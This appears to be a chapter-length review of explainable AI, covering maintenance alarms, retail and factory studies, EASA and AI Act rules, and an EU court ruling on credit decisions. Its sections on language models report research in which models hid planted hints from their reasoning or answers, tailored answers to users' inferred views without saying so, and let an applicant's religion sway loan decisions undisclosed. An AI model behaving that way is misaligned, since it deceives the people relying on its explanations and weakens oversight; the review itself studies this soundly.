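where *p* is the chance that the bearing really is worn. Any chance above 10% therefore justifies a stop. A technician should not have to work this out at two in the morning, so the manager needs to set the rule in advance. The manager also has to make clear that nobody will get into trouble for following it, because a technician who expects blame for an unnecessary stop may keep the conveyor running whatever the explanation.

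| | What the technician should see | What the manager should see |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Past alarms to practise on, including false ones, and a list of faults the monitor cannot detect | Test results from the factory's own motors, and the costs behind the rule for stopping |
| During | What changed, where and since when, a quick way to check it, and how long the decision can wait | Only exceptions, such as a technician who wants to depart from the rule |
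| After | What the old bearing looked like | The readings, the message on the screen, what the technician did and why, and whether the alarm was right |

The manager's record of the event also helps settle who is responsible. The manager answers for the rule if the technician followed it and the bearing turned out to be fine, but the technician bears some of the responsibility if they dismissed the alarm without checking it. The record has to include the message on the screen at the time, because an explanation generated a month later may come from an updated model.

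### False alarms and drift

The monitor makes 1,000 checks in four weeks. Suppose the bearing is worn in 10 of them and the monitor catches 9. Suppose it also raises a false alarm in 3% of the other 990 checks, or about 30. The monitor is right in about 97% of its checks, but only 9 of its 39 alarms (23%) are real. That is well above the 10% needed to justify a stop, but a technician who has opened three healthy motors in a row may start to ignore the alarms. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a similar problem in medicine, where systems with frequent false alarms gave clinicians more to review and disrupted their work. A good explanation helps people dismiss each false alarm faster, but it does not reduce the number of false alarms.

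Now the factory switches to a different lubricant, which makes healthy motors vibrate more. The model hasn't changed, but the data no longer resemble those it learned from, a problem called drift. If the false alarm rate rises from 3% to 8%, there will be about 79 false alarms in four weeks. Only 9 of 88 alarms, or about 10%, will be real, so stopping the conveyor will hardly be worth the cost.

The explanations on the screen would not reveal this, because each alarm would still come with an accurate message about increased vibration. The technician might suspect a problem after a bad week, but the manager could see it in a monthly count of how many alarms turned out to be right. A list of recent changes to machines, materials and suppliers would help to find the cause.

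Drift in the other direction is more dangerous because the monitor misses worn bearings and staff welcome the fewer alarms. Opening a few motors at random would reveal little when only 1% of checks involve a worn bearing. It would be better to examine every bearing the factory replaces in routine servicing and to look up what the monitor showed before each breakdown.

### Staff who overruled the model they understood

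In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) tested in a real company whether staff make better use of a model they can follow, as a manager might expect. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. Its employees decide how many of each product to send to each store.

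For half of these decisions, staff received recommendations from a simple model, a weighted average of the past three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays, and was much harder to follow. Staff accepted the machine learning model's advice more often. Where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and lower revenue.

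To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. When the simple model recommended a surprising number, staff tried to work out where it came from and often made up a story about what had gone wrong. For example, if a store sold 10 bags last week, 6 the week before and 4 the week before that, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the model recommends 7.6, or about 8 bags. An employee might decide that the 10 was a fluke and send 5. That may be correct, but the employee could tell an equally convincing story about almost any number. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting". Staff could not troubleshoot the opaque model this way because they could not see how it reached its numbers.

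The experiment does not show that clarity alone caused the difference. Staff knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model, and the researchers attribute the result to the combination of their involvement and the model's opacity. The simple model also ignored promotions and holidays, so staff had at least one good reason to doubt it. Involving experienced staff in testing is still sensible and inexpensive, but it could make people accept a bad model as readily as a good one unless the testers are free to reject it.

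Explaining the results of decisions may help more than explaining the model. IESE Business School describes research on seven sales campaigns at the fashion retailer Zara, where managers received price recommendations from software. Most were more likely to depart from the recommendations when they had too many to check. Zara later gave managers feedback on the revenue they had achieved and made that feedback easier to interpret. Those who had overruled the software the most then followed its recommendations more often.

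Staff can still have good reason to overrule a model when they know something it doesn't, such as that roadworks will close the street outside a shop next week. Habit is a worse reason to overrule it. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues note that managers often set uniform prices across markets, which may ignore local differences that an algorithm can take into account. An operations manager could ask staff to choose a reason whenever they overrule the system, and later compare the results. If overrides for "local event" usually turn out well and those for "looks too high" usually turn out badly, the manager can base a rule on that pattern.

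### Inspectors who could see where to look

Explanations did help in a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues gave workers 35 minutes to inspect pictures of 200 circuit boards, of which 28 had a defect such as a missing component. An AI system gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and a score below 90 suggested a defect. About half of the workers saw only the score, while the rest also saw a heat map highlighting the suspicious part of the board. The analysis covered 48 workers, who had almost 14 years' experience on average.

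Because most boards were fine, someone who approved all of them would have been right 86% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. Someone who approved every board would score only 50% on this measure. The researchers ran a similar experiment online with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays.

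| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory result is about the best an explanation can achieve. Workers with heat maps followed more of the right advice and rejected more of the wrong advice than workers without them, and took no longer, at about five seconds a board. Nearly three-quarters of those with heat maps did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

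The radiologists improved because they followed correct advice more often. With heat maps, they overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes, as one would expect from laboratory studies of overreliance. Senoner and colleagues conclude that heat maps helped experts both follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones, but only the factory results support the claim about overruling.

Even there, the evidence about wrong advice is limited. The accuracy figures imply that the AI made only five mistakes on the 200 boards and five on the 50 X-rays, so a few unusual pictures could have changed the results considerably. Also, nobody told the participants how accurate the AI was. The factory workers without heat maps did worse than the AI alone, partly because they overruled it when it was right, and a manager might have reduced that problem by telling them how accurate it was.

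### A chart that led engineers to two machines

Explanations can also help people who have weeks to think. *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) describes work with a semiconductor plant run by Hitachi ABB. The plant's transistor chips went through 200 processes, and some failed the final electrical test. The company had 3,614 measurements for each of 1,197 past batches but did not know which processes caused the failures.

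The researchers trained a model to predict each batch's yield, the share of chips that passed. They then used SHAP to estimate how much each measurement contributed to the prediction, and combined the contributions by process. Two processes stood out, one that implants impurities into the silicon and one that etches it. The plant's engineers said they could not change the measurements directly but could choose which machine did each job. The model's explanations showed which machine was associated with the best yield in each process.

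The company then tested the advice on 24 new wafers, the thin silicon slices from which it cuts chips. It split them into four groups of six and sent them through different machines. Yield is given on an adjusted scale from 0 to 100 to keep the company's real figures confidential.

| Implanting machine | Etching machine | Adjusted yield |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 38.2 |
| Recommended | Poor | 50.6 |
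| Poor | Recommended | 85.7 |
| Recommended | Recommended | 86.0 |

The gap between the first and last rows exaggerates the benefit, because the first group went through the machines with the worst records. Compared with the plant's average, the recommended machines reduced the loss of chips by 21.7%. Engineers also found likely physical causes. The poor implanting machines shed particles, and the loading mechanism of one type of etching machine scratched the wafers. When the company later used the method on another product, losses fell by 51.3%, though that figure only compares the months before and after the change.

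SHAP had ranked the implanting process as more important, but changing the etching machine helped far more. The ranking reflected all past batches, and the plant had used the poor implanting machines more often. A manager who spent the whole budget on the top-ranked process would have fixed the less harmful machine in this test. The experiment tested the machines, not how explanations affect people, so it does not show that the engineers would have failed without SHAP. However, the company's usual tools had missed both processes behind the later improvement.

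### What separates these cases

The most convincing difference is whether people could check the information in the explanation. A factory inspector can look at the highlighted spot and see that a component is missing. The chip engineers could not check as quickly, but they could examine the machines and run an experiment. Tapestry's staff knew how the simple model calculated its number, but they could not check it against next week's sales. Radiologists fall in between, because a faint shadow on an X-ray is harder to judge than a gap on a circuit board.

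Heat maps seem to help untrained people almost as much as experienced workers. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task online with untrained people, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 points for factory workers.

The explanations also drew attention to different things, the heat maps to the board itself and Tapestry's simple model to the calculation. In the apartment experiment described earlier, people who could see a model's formula were similarly worse at noticing an odd apartment. It is a reasonable guess that this difference in attention explains the different results, but nobody has tested it directly, and the Tapestry models differed in more than their clarity. If the guess is right, Tapestry's staff would do better with a screen showing upcoming promotions and past sales in similar weeks than with the formula.

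### Aviation's separate rules for operators and investigators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written separate guidance for these different needs. Its March 2024 concept paper previews future rules and is not yet binding. It defines "operational explainability" as giving end users, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, understandable information on how a system reached its results. Other objectives cover developers, the authorities that approve systems, and safety investigators, who need much more detail about how the model works.

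How much explanation the operator needs depends on what the system does. EASA sees no need for new kinds of explanation when AI only improves a display of nearby traffic. A system that recommends where to divert a flight needs to explain its recommendation, because the pilot has to decide whether to accept it. If a future system flies with no human end user, nobody would need an operational explanation, though investigators would still need to find out what went wrong.

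The guidance is most useful on timing:

- *In training*: pilots learn how the system works, so that they can later interpret its behaviour without a message.
- *Before an action*: the system warns the crew if what it is about to do will affect the flight. For example, lowering the landing gear changes how the aircraft performs.
- *During an action*: the crew gets information with long-term consequences for the flight.
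- *Afterwards*: the system gives explanations that would have been no help in an emergency, or that the crew asks for.

An explanation counts as relevant if the person receiving it can use it to assess whether the decision is appropriate. The factory inspectors and Tapestry's staff differed in roughly this way. This test is stricter than asking whether pilots find the explanation clear, which EASA covers separately.

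EASA's guidance is weakest on trust. It suggests adjusting the amount of detail in an explanation partly to how much people trust the system, since those who trust it may accept less. But people who trust a system too much are most likely to miss its mistakes, and giving them less to check could lead them to miss more. The agency does recognise that some explanations, such as a warning that the system is malfunctioning, should not increase trust.

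Its approach to drift is more practical. Developers have to define the conditions in which the model is supposed to work, and the system monitors whether it is still within them and how confident it is in its output. Training has to cover how to respond to a warning. For the conveyor, the warning might be a message that the vibration pattern is unlike anything in the training data, with an instruction to rely on the portable meter until an engineer has investigated.

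EASA also wants systems to record enough data for safety monitoring and accident investigation. People who monitor safety look for trends over long periods, as a manager does with the monthly count, but on a larger scale. Accident investigators need the exact sequence of inputs and outputs, and signs of any breakdown in communication between the crew and the system. On an aircraft, the recording has to survive a crash.

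The rules are still developing. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists a formal proposal from November 2025 for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, and a new issue of the concept paper, proposed in June 2026. The new issue extends the guidance to systems that work with a remote human or with no human, and was open for comments until 12 August, according to EASA's announcement (2026). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that a second formal proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

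In the conference paper, the agency warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions, and how the organisation will detect drift. A factory manager could ask a vendor the same questions.

### What the AI Act requires

EASA describes its November 2025 proposal as a way to apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Articles 13 and 14, in aviation. The two articles will apply directly in areas such as lending and recruitment, from December 2027 at the earliest.

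Article 13 is mainly useful to the manager. A provider has to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation using it, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The system must come with clear instructions. For the toy lender's model, these would have to cover:

- what the model is for, how accurate it is, and what could make it less accurate
- foreseeable uses or misuses that could put people's health, safety or rights at risk
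- where relevant, how well it works for particular groups and what input data it needs
- any features that help to explain its output, and information on how to interpret it
- the arrangements for human oversight
- planned changes, the maintenance it needs and how long it should last
- how to collect, store and interpret its logs

Article 14 concerns the person who oversees the system. In a bank, this would probably be the loan officer. The provider must design the system so that this person can do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

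| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when something is wrong | Know that the model treats a newcomer with no payment history as someone who has never missed a payment |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Check the records behind a refusal before signing the letter |
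| Interpret the output correctly | Know that 0.4 is an approval but close to the limit of 0.5 |
| Disregard or reverse the output | Approve the loan when the missed payments were a clerical error |
| Interrupt the system safely | Stop the automatic letters when the payment data fail to load |

Neither article requires a particular method such as SHAP or counterfactuals. Article 13 requires information about explanation features only "where applicable", so a provider could argue that its system has none to describe. The provider would then have to show that the bank can interpret the output appropriately in some other way. This allows for simple models and good training, but also for a vendor that supplies a long manual and a score with no explanation.

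Article 26 requires the bank itself to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't limit how many cases an officer may have to review in an hour. An officer with two minutes for each refusal may have every ability in the table but too little time to use them, so the manager's staffing decisions matter as much as the provider's design.

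Deployers also have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months may be too short to detect drift. An employer that wants to compare a recruitment model's scores with new hires' first-year performance would need to keep the records longer, within the limits of data protection law.

### Why people cannot say what they need

Asking people what explanations they need works less well than you might expect. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, studied how eight engineers and researchers at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck tried to define explanation requirements for a real product, Active Side Guard Assist. This safety feature detects cyclists and pedestrians beside a truck. The participants thought aloud as they collected requirements, wrote them down and checked them, using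 three standard methods at each step.

The participants had trouble from the start because they did not agree on what an "explanation" was. In brainstorming sessions, they drifted to familiar subjects such as performance and safety. Those who analysed the driver's tasks found it hard to see where an explanation belonged in the work.

These problems carried over into the later steps. The written requirements overlapped with others on fairness and accountability, and participants did not know how to make them measurable. When checking the requirements, they often discussed whether the wording was clear instead of whether an explanation would help anyone understand or decide. Those who checked legal compliance struggled with abstract legal terms and had no lawyer to ask.

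The results are preliminary and come from one company, and none of the eight took part as a driver. But if engineers who know the product cannot agree on what it should explain, a driver or technician who has never used it is unlikely to do better. People usually need an explanation when something surprises them, so drivers and technicians would have to predict what will surprise them about a system they have not yet seen fail. Their needs also change with the situation, and a technician who asks for full details in a meeting may want a single sentence at two in the morning.

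Habiba and colleagues plan to develop a better method and test it with the same company. In the meantime, when technicians practise on past alarms, a manager could ask what they would check first and what is missing from the screen, rather than asking in general what they need from an explanation. Their answers are likely to be more specific than what they would request in an interview.

The manager could then turn the answers into a requirement that a vendor can test. For example, when a loose sensor causes an alarm, at least nine out of ten technicians on the night shift must identify the cause within five minutes. If fewer do, the factory knows before it buys the system that the explanation does not work. A requirement such as "The system shall explain its alarms" is too vague to test.

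## Can a language model explain a decision in plain words?

A language model can write a clear paragraph about almost any decision, so it may help explain AI to people who cannot read a SHAP chart. It can be used in two different ways. A separate model can make the decision, and the language model then turns the numbers from a method such as SHAP into prose. Alternatively, the language model can make the decision itself and then write an explanation of it.

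Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three qualities of an explanation: whether it reflects what the model did, whether it seems coherent to people, and whether it helps them do what they want. Language models are very good at writing explanations that seem coherent, which makes it harder to notice when an explanation doesn't reflect what the model did.

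### Rewriting a chart as a letter

Suppose the lender has a SHAP chart comparing the refused applicant with a customer who has neither a low income nor missed payments. The chart attributes 0.3 of her 0.8 score to low income and 0.4 to missed payments. The lender gives these numbers to a language model and asks it to write a friendly letter. The letter might make four claims.

| Claim in the letter | What the toy model supports |
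|---|---|
| Missed payments were the main reason | True for this comparison, 0.4 against 0.3 |
| They suggest that you have trouble managing money | Nothing, because the model contains no causes |
| Your income leaves little room for the monthly repayments | Nothing, because the model has neither the size of the loan nor her expenses |
| We would have refused you even with a higher income | False, because she would have scored 0.4 and got the loan |

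The last mistake is easy to make. Subtracting income's 0.3 from 0.8 leaves 0.5, which is still a refusal. But SHAP gave income only half of the extra 0.2 for having both problems, and all of that 0.2 would disappear if her income were no longer low, so her score would fall to 0.4. An applicant who believed the letter might not reapply after a pay rise.

The second and third claims are harder to catch because they sound like things a bank would know. If the missed payments were a clerical error, the bank would also be accusing her of mismanaging her money based on its own mistake.

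A language model can also misreport information that looks wrong. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models report a document's claims as written. Claude Sonnet faithfully reported only about two-thirds of the claims that contradicted what it had learned, even though the documents sounded official. When it reasoned step by step first, it faithfully reported only about 10%, and it often presented the document as a parody or a thought experiment. The test used documents rather than charts, but the same habit could do harm when a language model explains a chart. In the pneumonia example described earlier, a model rated patients with asthma as lower risk. If a language model left out or altered that odd result in its explanation, a doctor would miss information they needed.

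The safest letter uses fixed sentences, with a program filling in the numbers. A lender that wants more natural prose could run the scoring model for every "what if" statement and give the language model only the results. An operations manager with no knowledge of AI could then check fifty letters a month and mark any reason that does not appear in the data behind them.

### Feeling that you understand a chart

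Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested how people react when a language model explains a chart. They recruited 128 people online and showed them charts from seven situations, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Each participant saw all seven charts twice, once without an explanation and once with one written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The order varied between participants. After each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they understood how the model worked and that they trusted its prediction.

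With the explanations, average perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose in all seven situations, and people who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. An earlier run with 63 people and an older model, GPT-4o, gave similar results.

Participants rated their own understanding, but nobody asked them what a chart meant or what the model would do with a new case, so someone who had completely misread a chart could still give the top rating. Schuff and colleagues had already found that people can feel better able to predict a system without predicting it any better. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text might create only an illusion of understanding. If so, the extra trust is also in doubt, because higher perceived understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of it.

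One of the explanations shows how trust can rise without better understanding. It accompanied a heat map of a circuit board from the Siemens factory study, and sensibly stated that the map showed where the fault might be but not what had caused it. It also gave the study's figures for how much heat maps had improved inspectors' accuracy. These figures are correct but are not shown in the heat map. The researchers had instructed the language model to include such improvements where available. Participants who read them had a new reason to trust the system, whether or not they understood the heat map any better.

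There was also no comparison with a text written by a person, or with one that was fluent but wrong. A wrong text would have been especially informative, because if it had raised the ratings just as much, the ratings would be a poor measure of an explanation's quality.

### Planting a hint

When a language model explains its own answer, there is no chart to compare the explanation with. Researchers therefore create a situation in which they know one of the causes. They usually look at the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, and proceed like this:

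1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes 40 answers and the model's reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those cases, the disclosure rate is 25%.

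In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this kind of test to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that planted suggestions could systematically change a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of honesty.

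Young repeated the test on 12 models with openly available weights. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not reliably better. When a hint had influenced their answer, models acknowledged it in 79% of cases if it was about a stolen answer key, but in only 36% if it was a reminder of their own supposed earlier answer.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. The figures therefore do not show that models became more honest between the two studies. Scores also depend on the scoring method. On the same set of cases, the average across all 12 models was 70% with one automatic judge and 83% with another procedure.

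### What the user gets to read

Many of these models write their reasoning in a separate channel and then give the user a shorter answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) took 10,506 cases where the model had followed the hint and searched both texts for words related to it.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
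| Reasoning leaves it out | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, the influence was visible in the reasoning but not in the answer. The most extreme model, GPT-OSS-120B, did not mention the hint in any of its 819 answers. A word search is crude, since it can miss a paraphrase, and some of the search words, such as "source" and "evaluation", might appear for unrelated reasons. Still, the gap is too large to ignore, and it matters most to end users, who often read only the answer. An operations manager investigating complaints should make sure that the system stores the reasoning too.

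### Newer models and other people's emails

A hint in an exam question is artificial. In an office, a language model is more likely to infer from someone's messages what they want to hear. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* with 15 open-weight models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They gave the models questions on which people disagree, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of the user's views.

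Sometimes the user's message contained the signs of the user's views, and sometimes a tool returned them, as if the model had looked up the user's emails or notes. The signs were either a plain summary of those views or raw emails from which the model had to infer them. The researchers then checked whether the model stated in its reasoning that it had decided to tailor the answer to the user.

All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the signs came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. To measure the overall problem, the researchers calculated

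hidden tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that admit it)

Hidden tailoring is the share of a model's answers that follow the user's preference without disclosing it. If half of the answers follow the preference and 40% of those disclose it, hidden tailoring is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. For every model, hidden tailoring was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the signs of the user's preference came from a tool.

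Simple instructions did not fix this. Telling the models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of them and widened it for four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because hidden tailoring increased when the signs were in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help either.

A bank's assistant with access to a manager's mailbox could therefore lean towards refusing a loan because the manager seems to want fewer risky customers, yet give only reasons about the applicant. Using a second AI model to catch such cases only partly works. When GPT-5.6 Luna read the transcripts, including the reasoning, it rated tailored answers as more suspicious than untailored ones a little over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

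### One sentence about religion

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for hidden influences on language models' decisions about loans, jobs and university places. For each suspected influence, they made two versions of an application that differed only in that respect and compared the decisions. An influence counted as hidden if it significantly changed the decisions but the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

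Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, refused one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Neither explanation gave religion as a reason. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, which the model treated as too serious a concern to overlook in the refusal but as outweighed by the applicant's good credit in the approval.

Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had changed. The average effect is small, and chance could explain a difference within a single pair of applications, but it is very unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

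An applicant who received either explanation would have no reason to doubt it. A loan officer could check the ratio, find it correct, and wrongly conclude that the explanation was correct too. The researchers found the problem only by changing one fact and running the application again.

### Is an omission the same as a false account?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) questions whether these tests measure faithfulness. It argues that any short account of a very complex calculation has to leave things out, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false.

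The researchers took cases that had failed the hint test and replaced the written reasoning with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than a fifth of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to the result even though it did not mention the hint. They also had small models answer the same question repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference for hints placed in technical labels or marked with black squares.

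This is a good reason not to dismiss all of a model's reasoning as an invention that hides the real one. Partly faithful reasoning is useful to a developer looking for clues, but it is less reassuring to the person receiving the decision, who gets one explanation rather than sixteen. If a letter mentions an applicant's debts but omits her religion, every sentence in it may be true. Yet if religion tipped the decision, she never learns the one fact that would have given her grounds to complain.

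### How a model adds 36 and 59

In a few simple cases, researchers can look inside a model and compare its method with its description of that method. In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the approximate size of the answer, and the other worked out the exact last digit. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

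The model probably learned to describe addition from text that people had written, and separately learned to do addition during training. This explanation does not require an intention to deceive.

Other models also add in ways that textbooks don't teach. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes how Llama-3.1-8B represents numbers as positions on several circles, like clock faces. On a circle that starts again after every 5, the sum of 8 and 6 lands on the same spot as 4, 9 and 19. The model needs a circle of 20 to distinguish 14 from those numbers. According to the paper, this discovery is a reason to trust the model's addition in new cases, because the method works generally.

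A language model can describe its method wrongly and still give the right answer. The wrong description does harm when people use it to work out where the model might fail. Someone who believed that the model added by carrying the 1 would test sums with a lot of carrying, and might miss cases where the rough estimate it actually used went wrong. They could at least check the total on a calculator. Nobody has traced a language model's loan decision in as much detail as its addition, and a refusal can't be checked so easily.

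### Longer answers, sources and doubt

Users cannot see any of this, so they judge an explanation by its appearance. Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people tended to overestimate how accurate language models' answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

Other signals are more helpful. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model expressed doubt in words, such as "I'm not sure, but". In a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, answers that listed sources were also associated with less overreliance, and inconsistencies in an explanation could alert people to a problem. But people clicked on the sources only 22–28% of the time, so the links may have worked partly because they looked respectable. That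 would be risky with real systems, which sometimes invent references.

Warren and colleagues made the sources easier to read. Their 208 participants saw eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw no real explanation. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

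People reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions and the explanations in 52%. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often they followed the AI.

| | No explanation | Explains the verdict | Explains the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 73% | 76% | 71% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 36% | 39% | 32% |
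| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The last row shows that people with an explanation were less likely to read all the evidence, presumably because the explanation seemed to make that unnecessary. Their decisions were not significantly worse here, but these explanations quoted the documents, so readers could easily compare the two. A fluent summary without quotations might have been harder to check.

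Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing. With the windmill claim, for example, the AI's verdict was "false" with 31% certainty, and the text listed phrases that raised or lowered that figure. A plainer statement, such as "the two documents disagree about this", would probably have helped them more.

The study does not prove that evidence prevents overreliance, because every participant had access to the documents. People also had five minutes for each claim, far more than a technician may have during an alarm. Without named sources, some participants treated documents with statistics as more credible, which is a poor test of quality. Still, showing people the evidence suits a workplace, where a loan officer, for example, would learn more from a link to the payment record than from another paragraph about it.

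### Letting people ask questions

People can ask for the explanation they need in a conversation, whereas the writer of a letter has to guess what they want to know. The refused applicant might want to compare herself with her brother, find out if a pay rise would help, or ask what "risk" means. Miller's account of how people explain things to one another supports using conversation. Truss and colleagues cite an earlier system, TalkToModel, which let people question a prediction model in ordinary language and improved their performance on tasks.

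In a conversation, a language model also has many more chances to add unsupported claims. Each reply addresses the user's own question, which can make it more convincing than a general letter. If a loan officer asks, "It was the missed payments, wasn't it?", a model that tailors its answers to the user may simply agree. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment with a conversational assistant among the studies suggesting that plain-language explanations can lead to overreliance.

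Whether a language model can explain a decision depends largely on where its replies come from. In the lender's case, the language model could handle the conversation while other parts of the system supply the facts.

| The applicant asks | Where the answer should come from | The answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would a higher income have helped? | A new run of the scoring model | Yes, the score would have been 0.4 |
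| Did you use my postcode? | The list of features | No, only income and missed payments |
| Which payments did I miss? | The payment record | The dates, with a way to dispute them |
| Why do missed payments count against me? | A text that the lender's staff have approved | Past borrowers who missed payments defaulted more often |
| Is that fair? | A member of staff | A reply from someone who can change the decision |

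The language model still has to interpret the question and report the result correctly, so the lender would need to test both steps. But staff can check each reply against a record, which they cannot do when the model answers from general knowledge of lending.

This arrangement works because a separate model made the decision. If the language model decides, the bank can still change one fact in the application and run it again, preferably several times because the answers may vary. That would show whether a higher income would have helped, but it would not reveal an influence that nobody thought to test. An applicant whose religion affected the decision, for example, has no reason to ask about it. The bank would have to look for such influences across thousands of applications before letting the model decide real ones.

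## What must a person be told about an automated decision?

In the European Union, someone refused credit by a computer can demand an explanation. It must describe what the system actually did, clearly enough for the person to understand the decision and contest it. A court established this in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, wanted to take out or extend a mobile phone contract. The phone company refused because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". This phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General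 Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The only explanation it had given CK was that certain social and demographic facts about her had "equal weighting" in her score.

CK still did not get an explanation. The City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the judgment, decided the company had already done enough, although the company had told her nothing new. She went to court again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert listed the data about her, the formula, the value the formula gave to each fact, and the ranges within which different answers counted the same. The expert said the company should also disclose the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK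 could check all this.

The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the phone company had refused her because of an assessment that it was poor. In 2022 the court asked the Court of Justice how much she was entitled to know, and the Court of Justice answered on 27 February 2025.

### What the company has to explain

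The Court of Justice ruled that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether this right existed. Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the GDPR mentions an explanation only in its preamble, and that some scholars read the binding articles as granting a much weaker right to be informed.

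A company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The court based this on the purpose of the right. The GDPR also lets people express their view and contest an automated decision, which is difficult if they don't know the reasons for it.

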